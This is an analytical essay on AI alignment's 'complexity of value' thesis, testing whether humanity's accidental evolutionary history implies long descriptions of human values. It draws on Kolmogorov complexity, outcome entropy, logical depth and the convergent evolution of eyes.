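# Do messy evolutionary origins make human values complex?

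## What is the claim, and what does "complex" mean in it?

Complexity of value is the thesis that no short rule or program can specify what human beings value. The usual argument is that evolution put human motives together through a long series of accidents, so human values have no short description. Writers on AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems act as people intend, have relied on this argument since the late 2000s because it bears on whether a programmer could ever write down a goal worth giving to a powerful machine. Older fields have also studied parts of the question. Evolutionary biologists disagree about how far accidents decide what evolves, moral philosophers have long disputed whether the many things people value reduce to one, and mathematicians have an exact measure of how long a description has to be.

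### From one criterion to many desires

The best-known statement of the argument is *Thou Art Godshatter*, a 2007 essay by the AI alignment researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, available on the site Read the Sequences. The title is a metaphor in which evolution is a god with a single purpose and human desires are the pieces left after that purpose shattered.

Natural selection favors genes according to one criterion, inclusive genetic fitness. This is roughly how many copies a gene leaves through its bearer's own offspring and through other relatives, each weighted by how closely related they are (a sister counts for half). No one had this concept before the twentieth century, and hardly anyone today has fitness as a goal. People enjoy sex with contraception and eat sweets that do them no good. Yudkowsky asks how a process with one criterion produced creatures who care about so many other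 things.

Evolution could in principle have produced a creature whose only goal is fitness and which knows that animals without food die. It would eat without needing hunger, and it would investigate its surroundings without needing curiosity, because it would know that investigation is useful. If fatty food stopped being good for it, it would stop eating fat. Yudkowsky grants that such a creature is possible. This concession matters because it means that all the effects of a long evolutionary history could be on what an organism knows, leaving what it wants quite simple.

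Yudkowsky traces the complexity of human wants to the order in which brains evolved their abilities. Brains that learn from reward existed for millions of years before any brain could reason about distant consequences. No early animal could work out that a youngster who eats fat in autumn will live through the winter, but genes that made fat taste good spread anyway, because eating fat and surviving went together. A useful reward signal has to correlate with reproduction over the long run and follow quickly on behaviour, so that the animal can learn from it. An apple tastes good right away, and the animal only has to find out how to get more apples. A proxy is something an organism evolved to seek because it went with reproductive success in the past. Many activities helped our ancestors to reproduce, so many proxies evolved. Yudkowsky's list has eating, nest-building, scaring off competitors,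 helping siblings, discovering truths, making alliances, arguing well and sex.

When human ancestors acquired general reasoning, they used it to get more of the rewards they already had. Adding a planner to the existing rewards took a fairly small change, while replacing them all with a single fitness goal would have meant rebuilding the whole system at once. A human engineer might do that, but selection could not in the time available, because it works through small variations in animals that already function. Yudkowsky compares the result to the human retina, which no engineer would have built backward. Later the environment changed, but the rewards stayed the same. In his phrase, one utility function "splintered into a thousand shards of desire".

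The essay argues from a plausible mechanism and contains no experiment or measurement. Its "thousand" is a figure of speech. The essay lists eight drives, which is not obviously a lot to write down. If the drives are complex, the complexity has to come from the details of what each one responds to, such as which faces or which kinds of puzzle set it off.

Yudkowsky also writes that another billion years of natural selection might well turn humans into the single-minded fitness maximisers he has just explained they are not. He points to *The Mote in God's Eye*, a novel by Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle, in which this is happening to an intelligent species that has stayed biological for a very long time. If he is right, the variety of human desires reflects how far selection had got when general intelligence appeared, and a longer history would have produced a simpler creature. His argument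 therefore needs a premise about time as well as one about patching, and "long, messy history" is a poor summary of the two.

Much of this debate took place on the discussion site LessWrong. Its page *Complexity of value* credits the essay with showing where the complexity of human values came from, and adds that anyone who knows this origin has no reason, in hindsight, to expect them to be simple. An earlier version on LessWrong's old wiki stated as fact that selection pressures become psychological drives, which keep operating whether or not they still help reproduction, and concluded that nobody should expect those drives to reduce to one thing. The later page introduces the same idea as "one hypothesis", which seems the better wording. Even if one fully accepts the mechanism, losing a reason to expect simplicity is weaker than having a reason to expect complexity. Getting from the first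 to the second requires a presumption that things have long descriptions unless something makes them short, and defenders of the thesis base that presumption on a counting argument about strings of symbols.

### Arbital's definition

The fullest statement of the thesis is in *Complexity of value*, an article in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment. Suppose a programmer tries to write an AI that will do the right things without observing humans any further. The thesis is that the AI's preferences would have to contain a large amount of information, and that any AI with a short goal would do unacceptable things. The thesis covers only goals that directly describe what sort of world to bring about. It excludes instructions such as "find out what people want and do that", which Arbital calls "meta" solutions.

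This definition does not involve evolution. The godshatter argument is one reason to believe the thesis, but the thesis could be true for some other reason, or false despite the argument.

Arbital introduces the idea through American moral philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures and people seem to value for their own sake. Yudkowsky's *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), a conference paper arguing that no simple design for a safe AI will work, cites the 1973 edition of Frankena's textbook *Ethics*. The list's eighteen entries are life and consciousness, health, pleasure, happiness, truth, wisdom, beauty, aesthetic experience, virtue, love and friendship, fair shares of good and bad, a well-proportioned life, power and achievement, self-expression, freedom, security, adventure and a good name. It ends in "etc.", which LessWrong's page describes as the tricky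 part, since a great many values may be missing.

Some entries might reduce to others. For example, people might want freedom only because it often makes them happier. Arbital's test is to imagine an agent that wants only happiness and has enormous power to produce it. That agent would have no use for freedom. It would make a large number of brains and fix each at maximum happiness. Anyone who objects to this outcome values something besides happiness. Most people do object, but the test doesn't work on a convinced hedonist, who can accept the outcome.

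Even so, eighteen nouns fit on a few lines, but Arbital denies that the list would fit on one page of Python code, mainly because the individual terms are hard to define. For example, a program would need to tell real friendship from its imitations, and nobody knows a short rule for that.

According to Arbital, three sub-propositions would together imply the thesis. The thesis also presupposes orthogonality, the claim that a mind of any level of intelligence can have almost any goal. One of the three, **intrinsic complexity**, is that value consists of a large number of independent facts which no simple rule generates. Arbital illustrates this with a programmer trying to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI first proposes a universe filled with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After further corrections, it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre,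 then a person living in a simulation. The programmer explains that relationships ought to be with real people, and then has to explain what a good relationship is. None of the answers follows from the ones before it. Arbital calls this "a very bad example" that may still convey the intuition. That seems fair, because the conversation shows that the programmer has more to explain but not how much more.

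**Incompressibility** is the proposition that attempts to reduce the whole collection of human values to an elegant principle will fail. Arbital takes Jeremy Bentham's reduction of value to pleasure to have failed, along with the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's later proposal to reduce it to progress in compressing sensory information. Incompressibility overlaps heavily with intrinsic complexity, since facts that no simple rule generates are already incompressible. But it also rules out a simple goal that differs from human values and still happens to bring about a world that humans would value. Arbital admits that there is no general proof of incompressibility and relies on the counting presumption.

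**Fragility** is the claim that optimising hard for a specification with a small part missing or wrong yields little or no value. Arbital's example is an exact 1,000-byte definition of worthwhile happiness. An AI with 950 of the bytes might achieve none of the possible value, rather than the 95% one would hope for, because the missing part was the requirement that somebody be conscious to enjoy the life. In one wording from LessWrong's revision history, the result could be 5%, nothing or less than nothing. These numbers are illustrative, not calculated. Arbital counts fragility as part of complexity of value, whereas LessWrong's page treats it as a separate thesis. LessWrong's usage is clearer because a person can consistently accept either thesis and reject the other.

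In the discussion under Arbital's article, a commenter doubted that the degree of complexity matters much. Even if everyone were certain they wanted only as much diamond as possible, the commenter argued, nobody would be confident enough to commit irrevocably to a written specification of that goal, so the practical problem would be much the same. The reply was that the degree of complexity matters for modest tasks. When a machine has to paint all the cars pink, for example, a simple, robust way to tell good outcomes from catastrophic ones would remove many of the difficulties. Neither side disputed that a simple value could still be hard to give to a machine safely.

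### Measuring the length of a description

"Complex" has a technical meaning in the thesis. It comes from algorithmic information theory, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at independently in the 1960s. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object $x$, written $K(x)$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs $x$ on a fixed universal computer and then halts. Take two strings of 24 digits:

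381381381381381381381381

509274618830271946653018

A program can produce the first string with an instruction like "print 381 eight times". If a lottery machine drew the second, the shortest program for it most likely quotes it in full. The gap widens with length. Extending the first pattern to a million digits adds only a few characters to the program, because only the number of repetitions changes, while a million digits from the lottery machine need a program about as long as the digits. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, give the corresponding cases for bits. A run of 10,000 ones has a program of about log 10,000 bits, and a sequence of fair coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to its own length.

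The other standard example is the digits of π, which look as disordered as the lottery draw even though a short program can print them forever. Reading through the digits and finding no pattern therefore doesn't show whether a short program exists. Likewise, looking over the variety of human wants doesn't show whether they have a short description.

The definition counts the program's length but not its running time. Arbital's article imagines a machine with only 100 states that picks out human value by re-running evolutionary histories, generating a hundred billion intelligent species and keeping one similar to humanity. If such a machine existed, human value would be simple by the strict definition. This is a big supposition, since the machine's test for similarity to humanity would also have to fit into the 100 states. Nobody could run the machine, and the article adds that running it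 would be a moral catastrophe because of all the minds it would create and discard. The article therefore counts the thesis as true if no viable and acceptable method of AI development offers a reliably knowable way to specify good preferences briefly. This condition concerns usable descriptions, so it could hold even if $K$ of human values were tiny.

Then there is the matter of language. A short program in one programming language may be long in another. Grünwald and Vitányi explain why this does less damage than one would fear. For any two general-purpose languages there is a constant $C$ such that, for every string $x$,

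$$|K_1(x) - K_2(x)| \le C.$$

This is because one can write a compiler for Java programs in, say, LISP. The compiler together with the shortest Java program for $x$ is a LISP program for $x$, so the shortest LISP program for $x$ is longer than the shortest Java program by at most the length of the compiler. That length is the same for every $x$, so it hardly matters for very long strings.

The choice of language can matter a great deal for a single object of modest length. *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) points out that the constant can be arbitrarily large in practice and mainly affects short strings, and Grünwald and Vitányi call a bare statement that some object has complexity $b$ "not very meaningful". Human values are a single object, and someone could invent a language in which the one-word command "flourish"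 stood for everything on Frankena's list and more. Human values would take one word in that language, but its compiler would have to contain the information that the word left out. It therefore helps that Arbital names Python, an ordinary language that nobody designed with the good life in mind.

Complexity also depends on what information the program is given. *Kolmogorov Complexity and Information Content* (2017) introduces the conditional complexity $K(x \mid y)$ as the complexity of $x$ when another string $y$ is given. It is the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$ with $y$ as input. Let $x$ be the lottery string and $y$ the same string written backward. Then $K(x)$ is large for a string of that length, but $K(x \mid y)$ is only about the length of the instruction "reverse it". A program can also print $x$ by generating $y$ and then converting it, so $K(x)$ can exceed $K(y)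 + K(x \mid y)$ by only a small overhead.

The value of $K(\text{values} \mid y)$ depends almost entirely on what $y$ is. If $y$ is the genome, what remains to be specified is whatever upbringing, culture and the surrounding world contribute. If $y$ is a complete record of living human beings, all that remains might be a rule for reading their values off it, and that rule might be short, though Arbital says that no one currently knows one. This is the mathematical version of the earlier exclusion of "meta" solutions, which are short programs that take human beings as an input that doesn't count toward their length. It is consistent to hold that $K(\text{values})$ is huge and $K(\text{values} \mid \text{humans})$ is small, and much of the research on teaching AI systems what people want is a bet on that combination.

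No general procedure computes $K$. A compression program such as gzip can show that a string has a description of at most a certain length, but someone may later find a shorter one. A short formula that captured human values would therefore refute the thesis, while failed formulas such as Bentham's, however many there were, would make it more likely but would not prove it.

### Whose values, and at what stage?

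The other ambiguous word is "values". It can mean evolved drives, which are the motivations and reward signals that the genome builds into a person. It can also mean learned values, which are what an adult wants and cares about after a lifetime of learning, or reflective values, which are what that person would endorse after full and careful reflection. A taste for sugar is a drive, while love of a particular piece by Bach is a learned value. Deciding that you would be better off without your appetite for status is a step towards reflective values.

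*Thou Art Godshatter* moves through all of these without distinguishing them. Its mechanism explains drives, but it also mentions that animals must learn for themselves which prey tastes best. By the end, it lists "the music of long-dead Bach on a CD" among the tastes that evolution left behind, though evolution cannot have selected for a taste for Bach specifically. Arbital's thesis is about what an AI ought to bring about, which is closest to reflective values. The article concedes that settling the thesis first requires an account of ethics such as reflective equilibrium (roughly, the judgements and principles a person would arrive at after adjusting each to fit the other). So the evidence is about drives, while the conclusion is about something closer to reflective values.

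The answer may well differ between drives, learned values, and the values a person would hold after reflection. Apart from what comes from the cellular machinery that reads the genome and the normal conditions of growing up, drives cannot contain more information than the genome does. Learned values have no such limit, since a person takes in information every waking hour and some of it ends up in what they care about, such as the names and faces of their children. Reflection could make values simpler or more complex. A person might discard most of their wants as mere habit, or might find reasons to keep nearly all of them and add distinctions they had never noticed. LessWrong's page allows for the first possibility, granting that one can coherently suppose that only some human values are morally relevant and that these form a manageable subset.

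### Origin, content, fragility, arbitrariness

Complexity of origin depends on how long the process that produced the values ran and how many accidents affected its outcome. Complexity of content is the Kolmogorov complexity $K$ of the values themselves. *Kolmogorov Complexity and Information Content* treats $K$, up to the additive constant, as an intrinsic property of the string, so two identical strings have the same complexity even if one came from a lottery machine and the other from a thousand years of scholarship. Tossing a coin is a very simple process, but it almost always yields strings with no short description. Conversely, in Yudkowsky's scenario, a billion more years of selection would produce creatures with only one goal.

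Arbital's article supplies a better example of the second kind, apparently unintentionally, when it contrasts values with truth-finding. Natural selection shaped human brains on questions such as where the fruit is and which snakes are poisonous, and those same brains later worked out general relativity. Arbital's explanation is that truth-finding has a simple core, roughly a preference for simpler hypotheses and for those that match the evidence, and that selection on the messy particular questions was enough to produce it. Values, according to the article, have no such core. But both faculties came from the same lineage and the same patchwork evolution. If that history could produce a faculty with a compact core in one case, it doesn't show that the other faculty lacks one. The argument has to rest on something specific to values, perhaps that true beliefs are useful in all environments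 while nothing comparable corrects desires.

Fragility is about how much the result changes when a specification is slightly wrong. LessWrong's page gives the example of a telephone number, where getting nine of the ten digits right does not connect the caller to someone 90% similar to a friend. A telephone number is also very short, so it is fragile but hardly complex. A photograph of a forest takes a long description, but it looks almost the same after losing a few thousand pixels.

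Finally, a value can be arbitrary without being complex. *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* is a fable on LessWrong about a species that cares only about sorting pebbles into heaps, where the correct heaps are those with a prime number of pebbles. This value can be stated in one line, yet it is as arbitrary as a value could be. A commenter wrote that human intuitions about correctness are, in an absolute sense, just as arbitrary as the pebble-sorters' and "vastly more complex". Calling values arbitrary can mean either that a different history would have produced different ones, or that no argument for them would move a mind that did not already share some of them. If every social species in the universe evolved a dislike of cheats, that dislike would not be arbitrary in the first sense but could still be arbitrary in the second.

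## Does a long, accidental history force a long description?

A long history adds very little to a description if no accidents happen along the way. In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), the IBM physicist Charles Bennett describes a toy world without accidents, a row of black and white cells that changes under a fixed rule. At each step, a cell returns to the colour it had one step earlier, or takes the opposite of that colour if exactly two of its four nearest neighbours are now black. Bennett starts the row from a repeating pattern with one flaw in it, and a wake spreads out from the flaw, growing larger and more intricate.

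This process is deterministic, so anyone can reproduce the state after $t$ steps from the rule, the starting pattern and $t$ itself, which takes about $\log_2 t$ bits to write down. Four billion years is about $1.3 \times 10^{17}$ seconds. If the world ran like Bennett's cells at one step per second, that much history would add 57 bits to the description of its final state, and another four billion years would add one more bit.

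As far as anyone can tell, chance affects evolution by influencing which mutations occur and which animals drown before they breed. The inference from messy origins to complex values therefore has to rest on these accidents, and information theory gives an exact account of how much information they add.

### How many ends a history can reach

Let $P$ be the process that produced human values, including the environment it ran in, and let $p(V)$ be the probability that it ends with the values $V$. If a program can compute these probabilities, then

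$$K(V \mid P) \le \log_2 \frac{1}{p(V)} + c,$$

where $c$ is the same for every process and every end state. The left-hand side is the length of the shortest program that outputs $V$ when $P$ comes free.

A program that has $P$ can go through the possible end states and their probabilities and give each one a codeword, with shorter codewords for likelier end states. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* describes one way of doing this, the Shannon–Fano code, in which an end state with probability $p$ gets a codeword less than one bit longer than $\log_2(1/p)$. For example, an end state that comes up in one run out of eight gets three bits. A description of $V$ then consists of its codeword and some fixed instructions for building the code, and includes nothing about the route to $V$.

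The average of $\log_2(1/p(V))$ over all possible runs is the outcome entropy of the process, $H(P)$. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, proved that no code can have an average length below the entropy. The shortest programs for the various ends form a code themselves, so the average of $K(V \mid P)$ is at least $H(P)$, and it exceeds $H(P)$ by no more than a constant. When the process doesn't come free, the description has to pay for it too. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) gives the result as

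$$H(P) \le \sum_V p(V)\,K(V) \le H(P) + K(P) + c,$$

where $K(P)$ is the length of the shortest program that computes the probabilities. So the bits that accidents add depend on how many different ends the history could reach and on how evenly the chances are spread over them.

Evolutionary biologists often picture fitness as height on a landscape. Suppose a population moves over this landscape in random steps and keeps only the steps that take it uphill. If there is one peak, and a thousand steps are enough to reach it, the population always ends at the summit. A full record of its route might take a thousand bits or more, but describing the end state takes only the instruction "go to the top", which adds no more than a constant to the description length. If the landscape instead has 1,024 peaks, each equally likely to be where the population ends up, specifying the peak takes $\log_2 1{,}024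 = 10$ bits. It still takes 10 bits after a million steps, provided that a population on a peak stays there.

The average number of bits needed to identify the peak is lower when some peaks are more likely than others. If half of all runs end at the same peak and the rest are spread equally over the other 1,023, the average falls to about six bits, because half the runs need only one bit, meaning "the usual peak", and the rest need eleven.

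Arbital's hypothetical specification of worthwhile happiness is 1,000 bytes, or 8,000 bits, long. For accidents alone to supply that much, the history would need the equivalent of $2^{8000}$ equally likely end states. A sequence of 8,000 independent coin tosses has exactly that many outcomes, and if each toss permanently settles some detail, the end state keeps all 8,000 bits. A population on the landscape with one peak can make just as many random moves, but it ends at the same peak regardless, so those moves add no bits to the end state.

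### Accidents that last and accidents that wash out

Bennett compares the sun and the earth to show that natural objects differ in how much of their history they preserve. The sun's ratio of hydrogen to helium is evidence of its age, but its hot, turbulent gas soon wipes out details such as where the sunspots were. The solid earth preserves many details of its past.

Like the earth, living things carry lasting marks of their history. Bennett (1994), in *Complexity in the Universe*, calls these marks "frozen accidents", meaning evolutionary choices that might just as well have gone otherwise. He points out that much DNA codes for nothing, and that proteins apparently doing the same job in different species differ by several percent. He thinks it reasonably certain that at least several percent of a genome's coding capacity transmits frozen accidents. From this he estimates that two distant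 cells of a higher organism share at least a hundred megabits of information, about twelve million bytes.

This is good evidence that evolution stores many accidents, and a defender of complex values could reasonably start from it. But the proteins do the same job, so much of the entropy in their sequences disappears when one describes only what they do. Whatever genes determine can't vary more than the genes themselves, but it can vary much less. For human drives, the relevant number is how many motivationally different creatures evolution could have produced, and a hundred megabits of genetic variation is at best an upper limit on how much of that variety the genome could record.

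An experiment with a mould illustrates how evolution can reach the same result by many routes. *Evolutionary accessibility of mutational pathways* (2011) studies the fitness of *Aspergillus niger* with combinations of eight mutations. It counts a route to a target genotype as accessible if it uses the fewest possible mutations and each one raises fitness. It concludes that evolution should be able to reach the best combination, but would rarely repeat a route because there are so many. Eight mutations can occur in 40,320 orders. If each order were equally likely, recording the one a population took would require about 15 bits, but a description of the resulting mould would not need that record.

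An accessible peak isn't certain to be reached, however, because a population can climb by another route to a lower peak and stay there. Eight mutations in a mould are also very different from the motives of an ape. But the result does show that an unrepeatable history can lead to a repeatable outcome. Eyes, which evolved separately in many lineages, are a much larger example.

### What the environment contributes

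Even perfect convergence doesn't guarantee a short description, because the bound on $K(V \mid P)$ doesn't count the information needed to describe the process, which includes the environment. Grünwald and Vitányi illustrate the general point with a source that only ever sends one of two messages. Its entropy is at most one bit, but each message can be arbitrarily complex.

In a biological version, suppose an island has a thousand species of plant, some of them poisonous, with no short rule for which ones. Animals arrive and evolve inborn tastes. Every time this process is re-run, the descendants end up avoiding exactly the poisonous plants, so the outcome entropy is zero. Someone who can examine the island can describe the animals' tastes in a few words, as a dislike of whatever is poisonous there, but without that access the description takes about a thousand bits, one for each species,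 because it must also specify which plants are poisonous.

In general, then,

$$K(V) \le \log_2 \frac{1}{p(V)} + K(P) + c,$$

and a long description can come from either of the first two terms. This weakens one popular way of attacking complexity of value, which is to argue that evolution would have produced much the same drives again. It might have done so because the same foods, predators and rivals were there each time, and a description of human drives might have to include a lot about them.

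But $K(P)$ is only an upper bound, because evolution doesn't always build an environment's detail into organisms. Suppose the island animals instead evolve to avoid any plant that made them ill the last time they ate it. Each animal then learns the thousand bits during its life, so they never enter the genome, and a short rule describes what evolution built. Arbital gives a similar account of truth-finding, in which human ancestors faced a huge variety of factual questions and evolved something general enough to answer new ones. Whether an environment's detail ends up in evolved drives depends on whether selection stored answers or a way of finding them, and you can't tell which happened from the outcome entropy.

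### The counting argument

The presumption that things have long descriptions unless something makes them short comes from a different counting argument. Arbital observes that most 1,000-byte strings don't compress, and that "fewer than 1 in 1024" of them will fit into 990 bytes. It concludes that we should strongly expect every clever reduction of human value to a simple principle to fail, even before we look at the details.

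The figure is true, but a much stronger bound holds. There are $2^{8000}$ strings of 1,000 bytes, and fewer than $2^{7921}$ programs of at most 990 bytes (7,920 bits). Each program outputs only one string, so fewer than one 1,000-byte string in $2^{79}$, or about one in 600,000 billion billion, has a program that short. One in 1,024 is the right bound for a saving of more than ten *bits*, so the article's figure may come from confusing bits with bytes.

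This counting argument assumes that all strings are equally likely. A 1,000-byte table of the positions of Mars in the night sky can be compressed because the planet's motion generates it and the laws of that motion are short. Yet the count would put the odds against any law that shortens the table by even ten bytes at $2^{79}$ to one, which is badly wrong. The count gives sensible odds only if we know nothing about where the string came from. We know that human values came from evolution, which doesn't draw organisms at random from a list of all possible ones. Bennett argues that organised objects typically contain less information than random sequences of the same length, because they have to work or mean something.

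A version of the argument allows for this. If any process $P$ produces each outcome $V$ with probability $p(V)$, the chance of getting an outcome whose shortest program, given $P$, is at least $c$ bits shorter than $\log_2(1/p(V))$ is at most $2^{-c}$. This follows from the Kraft inequality, which limits how many short codewords a code can contain. If $P$ draws 1,000-byte strings with equal probability, this is essentially Arbital's count. If $P$ is evolution, the result depends on how probable evolution makes each outcome, and it may favour simple ones. If human evolution had $2^{8000}$ equally likely outcomes, a short description of human values given $P$ would be extremely unlikely. If it had 1,024, the theorem would give a probable minimum of only about ten bits.

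So the counting argument supports a long description once somebody has shown that the outcome entropy was high. That has to be shown separately, which seems to me the main gap in the case from messy origins.

Some defenders of the thesis put the argument in terms of minds instead of strings. They call it an antiprediction, a claim that needs no special evidence because it doesn't single out an unlikely possibility. Few possible goals are simple, they argue, and a creature would have a simple one only if something had built it cleanly around that goal. Humans are full of accidental complications, so expecting them to have simple values would be like expecting the air in a room to gather in one corner and arrange itself in a grid.

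Critics answer that simplicity isn't rare everywhere. Much of mathematics consists of simple things, so somebody has to argue that minds belong among the things that tend not to be simple. They also point out that a complicated brain may have complications that nobody would count as values. A person with Tourette's syndrome may swear involuntarily, and some people get addicted to gambling more easily than others, but it would be odd to say that either fact describes what these people care about. (Whether people would disown most of their apparent wants on reflection is a further question.)

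The comparison with air helps the critics more than the defenders. Listing the position of every molecule in the room would take an astronomical number of bits, and physicists can reasonably treat the possible arrangements as about equally likely because collisions keep mixing the gas. Yet temperature, pressure and volume describe the same air well enough for heating the room. Counting possible minds doesn't show whether human values are more like the list of positions or the three numbers. The remark about accidental complications is better evidence because it concerns how evolution builds brains, and so bears on $p$.

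### Logical depth

A long history does tend to raise a different quantity, logical depth, which Bennett worked out in detail in 1988. An object's logical depth is roughly the time that the shortest program that produces it, or one nearly as short, takes to run. Bennett treats the shortest program as the most plausible explanation of the object, so its running time represents the number of steps in the object's most plausible history.

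Under the exact definition, an object is $d$-deep with $s$ bits of significance if every program that outputs it in fewer than $d$ steps is compressible by at least $s$ bits. The definition needs $s$ because some program can always produce the object quickly by quoting it in full. If the object is deep, that program is much longer than necessary. Bennett treats the program as an explanation of the object, and its excess length as ad hoc assumptions that make the explanation implausible.

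A string of a million zeros is shallow because a short program can print it quickly. A million coin tosses are also shallow, because a program that simply quotes them is about as short as any that prints them. In *Measuring Complexity*, Szabo (1994) compares a hot gas with the DNA of a California condor. Both take a great many bits to describe, but the gas is shallow because it is trivial to make another like it. The condor's DNA is deep because evolution took millions of years to separate it from a vast number of failed birds. Szabo adds that depth measures how much work it took to produce something, not how valuable it is.

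Bennett proved that a fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, and that a fast random process can do so only with low probability. Depth therefore needs a long computation somewhere in the past, but a long past doesn't guarantee depth. Old rocks contain isotopes that reveal their age, but Bennett wouldn't call them deep if a computer could simulate their ageing quickly.

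In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*, Bennett imagines replacing every accident in the earth's history with the output of a pseudorandom generator, a deterministic program whose results look like chance. He writes that the complex objects in this substitute world would have very little Kolmogorov complexity, yet about the same depth as if real chance had produced them. Its animals would have drives as patched-together as ours, from a history just as long and messy. Yet a short program could produce those drives from the laws of nature, the starting conditions, the generator and the animals' place in that history. If the generator were good enough, the inhabitants could not use any practical test to find out which kind of world they lived in, and they would have no better chance than we have of finding the short program.

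Depth also matters to anyone who needs a usable description. If an object is $d$-deep with $s$ bits of significance, then any program that produces it in fewer than $d$ steps is at least about $s$ bits longer than the shortest one. A long history might therefore leave human values with a short program that takes too long to run, so that any practical description would be long. The extra length is limited, because a program can always quote the full list of values quickly, and a long history doesn't make that list longer.

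### Re-running evolution

Arbital's imaginary 100-state machine, which finds human value by re-running evolution through a hundred billion intelligent species, would be a short program with an enormous running time. How could such a short program pick out human beings?

Suppose the program's author knew which of the species resembled humanity and wrote that species' number into the program. Picking one out of a hundred billion takes 37 bits, about as much as five typed characters. A number that short is enough only if something close to human values turns up about once in a hundred billion histories. If the chance were $2^{-8000}$, the program would have to run on the order of $2^{8000}$ histories to produce a match, and the number identifying the match would be about 8,000 bits long. Re-running evolution therefore doesn't get around the entropy bound, because the species' number has to contain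 the information about accidents that a description of $V$ would have recorded.

In Arbital's version, the machine recognises the right species by its similarity to humanity, so no number is necessary. But if a short test can single out human values, they already had a short description given $P$. Allowing a rough match does help, because more histories then count as successes. The program would also need a rule for determining the values of the creatures it found.

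The running time would be impractically long in any case. If each species took four billion years to evolve, as ours roughly did, the machine would have to simulate about $4 \times 10^{20}$ years of planetary history.

Arbital's thesis covers only descriptions that a real project could acceptably run. This excludes the machine, which would use too many resources and would create and discard minds. A long history can therefore support the thesis through depth even if its accidents added few bits, provided there is no shortcut. Evolution took a very long time to give people a disgust at rotting meat, but we can describe the disgust without simulating the deaths of everyone who lacked it.

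### Simple values and complicated outcomes

The complexity of values is also easy to confuse with the complexity of their outcomes. The cryptographer Wei Dai separates the two in *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome*. He imagines an alien with all the values of a typical human and one more, an overriding wish to fill the universe with orgasmium, a hypothetical material that does nothing but feel pleasure. As long as the alien can't fulfil this wish, it behaves much like anyone else. But a superintelligent AI with the alien's values would make the universe very uniform, even though those values are at least as complex as ours.

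Dai thinks something similar could be true of humans. A galaxy's resources may easily satisfy most human desires, and only a few may keep benefiting from more. Those few would then shape most of the future, and an AI with only those values might deliver almost everything people want. He notes that this requires the total value to be the sum of the separate values. If an easily satisfied value instead *multiplies* the others, so that the total is zero without it, leaving it out would be a disaster.

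He also remarks that simple values can lead to complex outcomes. If someone's only goal were to own one copy of every book ever printed, that goal would fit in a sentence, but describing their library would take millions of volumes. The extra information comes from the world. The same applies to the variety of human behaviour that makes complexity of value seem obvious. A record of everything people cook would be very long even if a few simple tastes explained all of it, because it would also have to describe the plants, animals and climates of every region.

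## What converged when eyes evolved many times?

Eyes are the standard example of convergent evolution, in which separate lineages independently evolve similar solutions. Very long series of accidents seem to have repeatedly produced something that can be described in one sentence. If human drives are like eyes in this way, that would be a reason to doubt that messy origins make values complex.

The case for many origins began with how much eyes differ. In 1977, Luitfried von Salvini-Plawen and Ernst Mayr took the diversity of light-sensing cells as evidence that these cells had evolved many times, and *The new biology* gives their count as 40 to 65 origins. Genetic work has since undermined part of this argument, but the claim that whole eyes evolved many times has held up better. Nilsson (2009) concludes in *The evolution of eyes and visually guided behaviour* that eyes differ so much in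 structure between the main animal groups that they must mostly have evolved independently. In *Comparative Analysis of Convergent Jellyfish Eyes*, Picciani, Berger and colleagues (2025) report at least nine origins among jellyfish and their relatives alone.

### From a flat patch to a lens

Nilsson and Pelger (1994), in *A pessimistic estimate of the time required for an eye to evolve*, estimated how long selection would need to turn a flat patch of light-sensitive cells into an eye with a focused lens. The patch, which lies between a transparent protective layer and a layer of dark pigment, can detect how bright the surroundings are but little about where the light comes from. If the patch sinks into a pit, the walls shade some cells from light on one side, which gives a rough sense of direction. A deeper pit with a narrower mouth gives a sharper but dimmer image. A lens avoids this trade-off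 by focusing light gathered through a wide opening. In the model, the lens forms gradually as protein becomes denser in the transparent tissue.

The model assumes that selection constantly favours any change that lets the eye pick up more spatial detail. It also assumes that change is slow: in each generation, some length, width or protein density changes by only 0.005%. Nilsson and Pelger measured the total distance in steps of 1%, so that doubling a single length takes 70 steps, and the whole transformation came to 1,829 steps. The number of generations $n$ then follows from

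$$1.00005^{\,n} = 1.01^{1829},$$

which gives about 364,000. At one generation a year, that is less than half a million years, and animals have had eyes for roughly 500 million.

*The Evolution of Complex Organs* points out that this is a theoretical model, though people often call it a simulation. It has no random mutations, and its population cannot evolve towards a different design. Nilsson and Pelger laid out one path on which every step is an improvement and calculated how fast selection could move a population along it. This is good evidence that the path is open and short, but not that it is the only one or that a given lineage will take it. The model also starts with working light-sensitive cells and leaves out the nerves that make use of the image. *Exploring the Tempo of Eye Evolution through a Web Interface Application* presents a tool for varying the model's assumptions and reports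 preliminary support for the speed estimate, but adds that a more exact figure would have to take the nerves into account.

Squid and octopuses have lens eyes, but other molluscs have mirror, pinhole or compound eyes, as Yoshida and Ogura (2011) point out in *Genetic mechanisms involved in the evolution of the cephalopod camera eye*. *Nautilus*, a relative of the squid, has a pinhole eye with no lens or cornea. Under the model's assumptions it would have gained a lens long ago, so selection on *Nautilus* has presumably not kept favouring a sharper image. Still, optics allows only a limited number of designs. If there were ten, all equally likely, specifying which one a lineage had reached would take just over three bits.

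### The squid's eye and the human eye

Vertebrates and cephalopods (squid, octopuses and their relatives) both have camera eyes, in which a lens focuses an image onto a sheet of light-sensitive cells called the retina. Their last common ancestor had no image-forming eye, so biologists treat the resemblance as a textbook case of convergent evolution.

Vertebrate and cephalopod eyes differ in their details. In a vertebrate eye, light passes through several layers of other cells before it reaches the receptors. Yudkowsky used this backward retina to illustrate evolution's patchwork. In a squid or octopus, light reaches the receptors directly. The receptors are also different kinds of cell, which store their light-sensitive protein in differently built membranes and respond to light with opposite changes in voltage. In the embryo, a vertebrate's retina grows out of the brain, while a cephalopod's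 forms from the skin.

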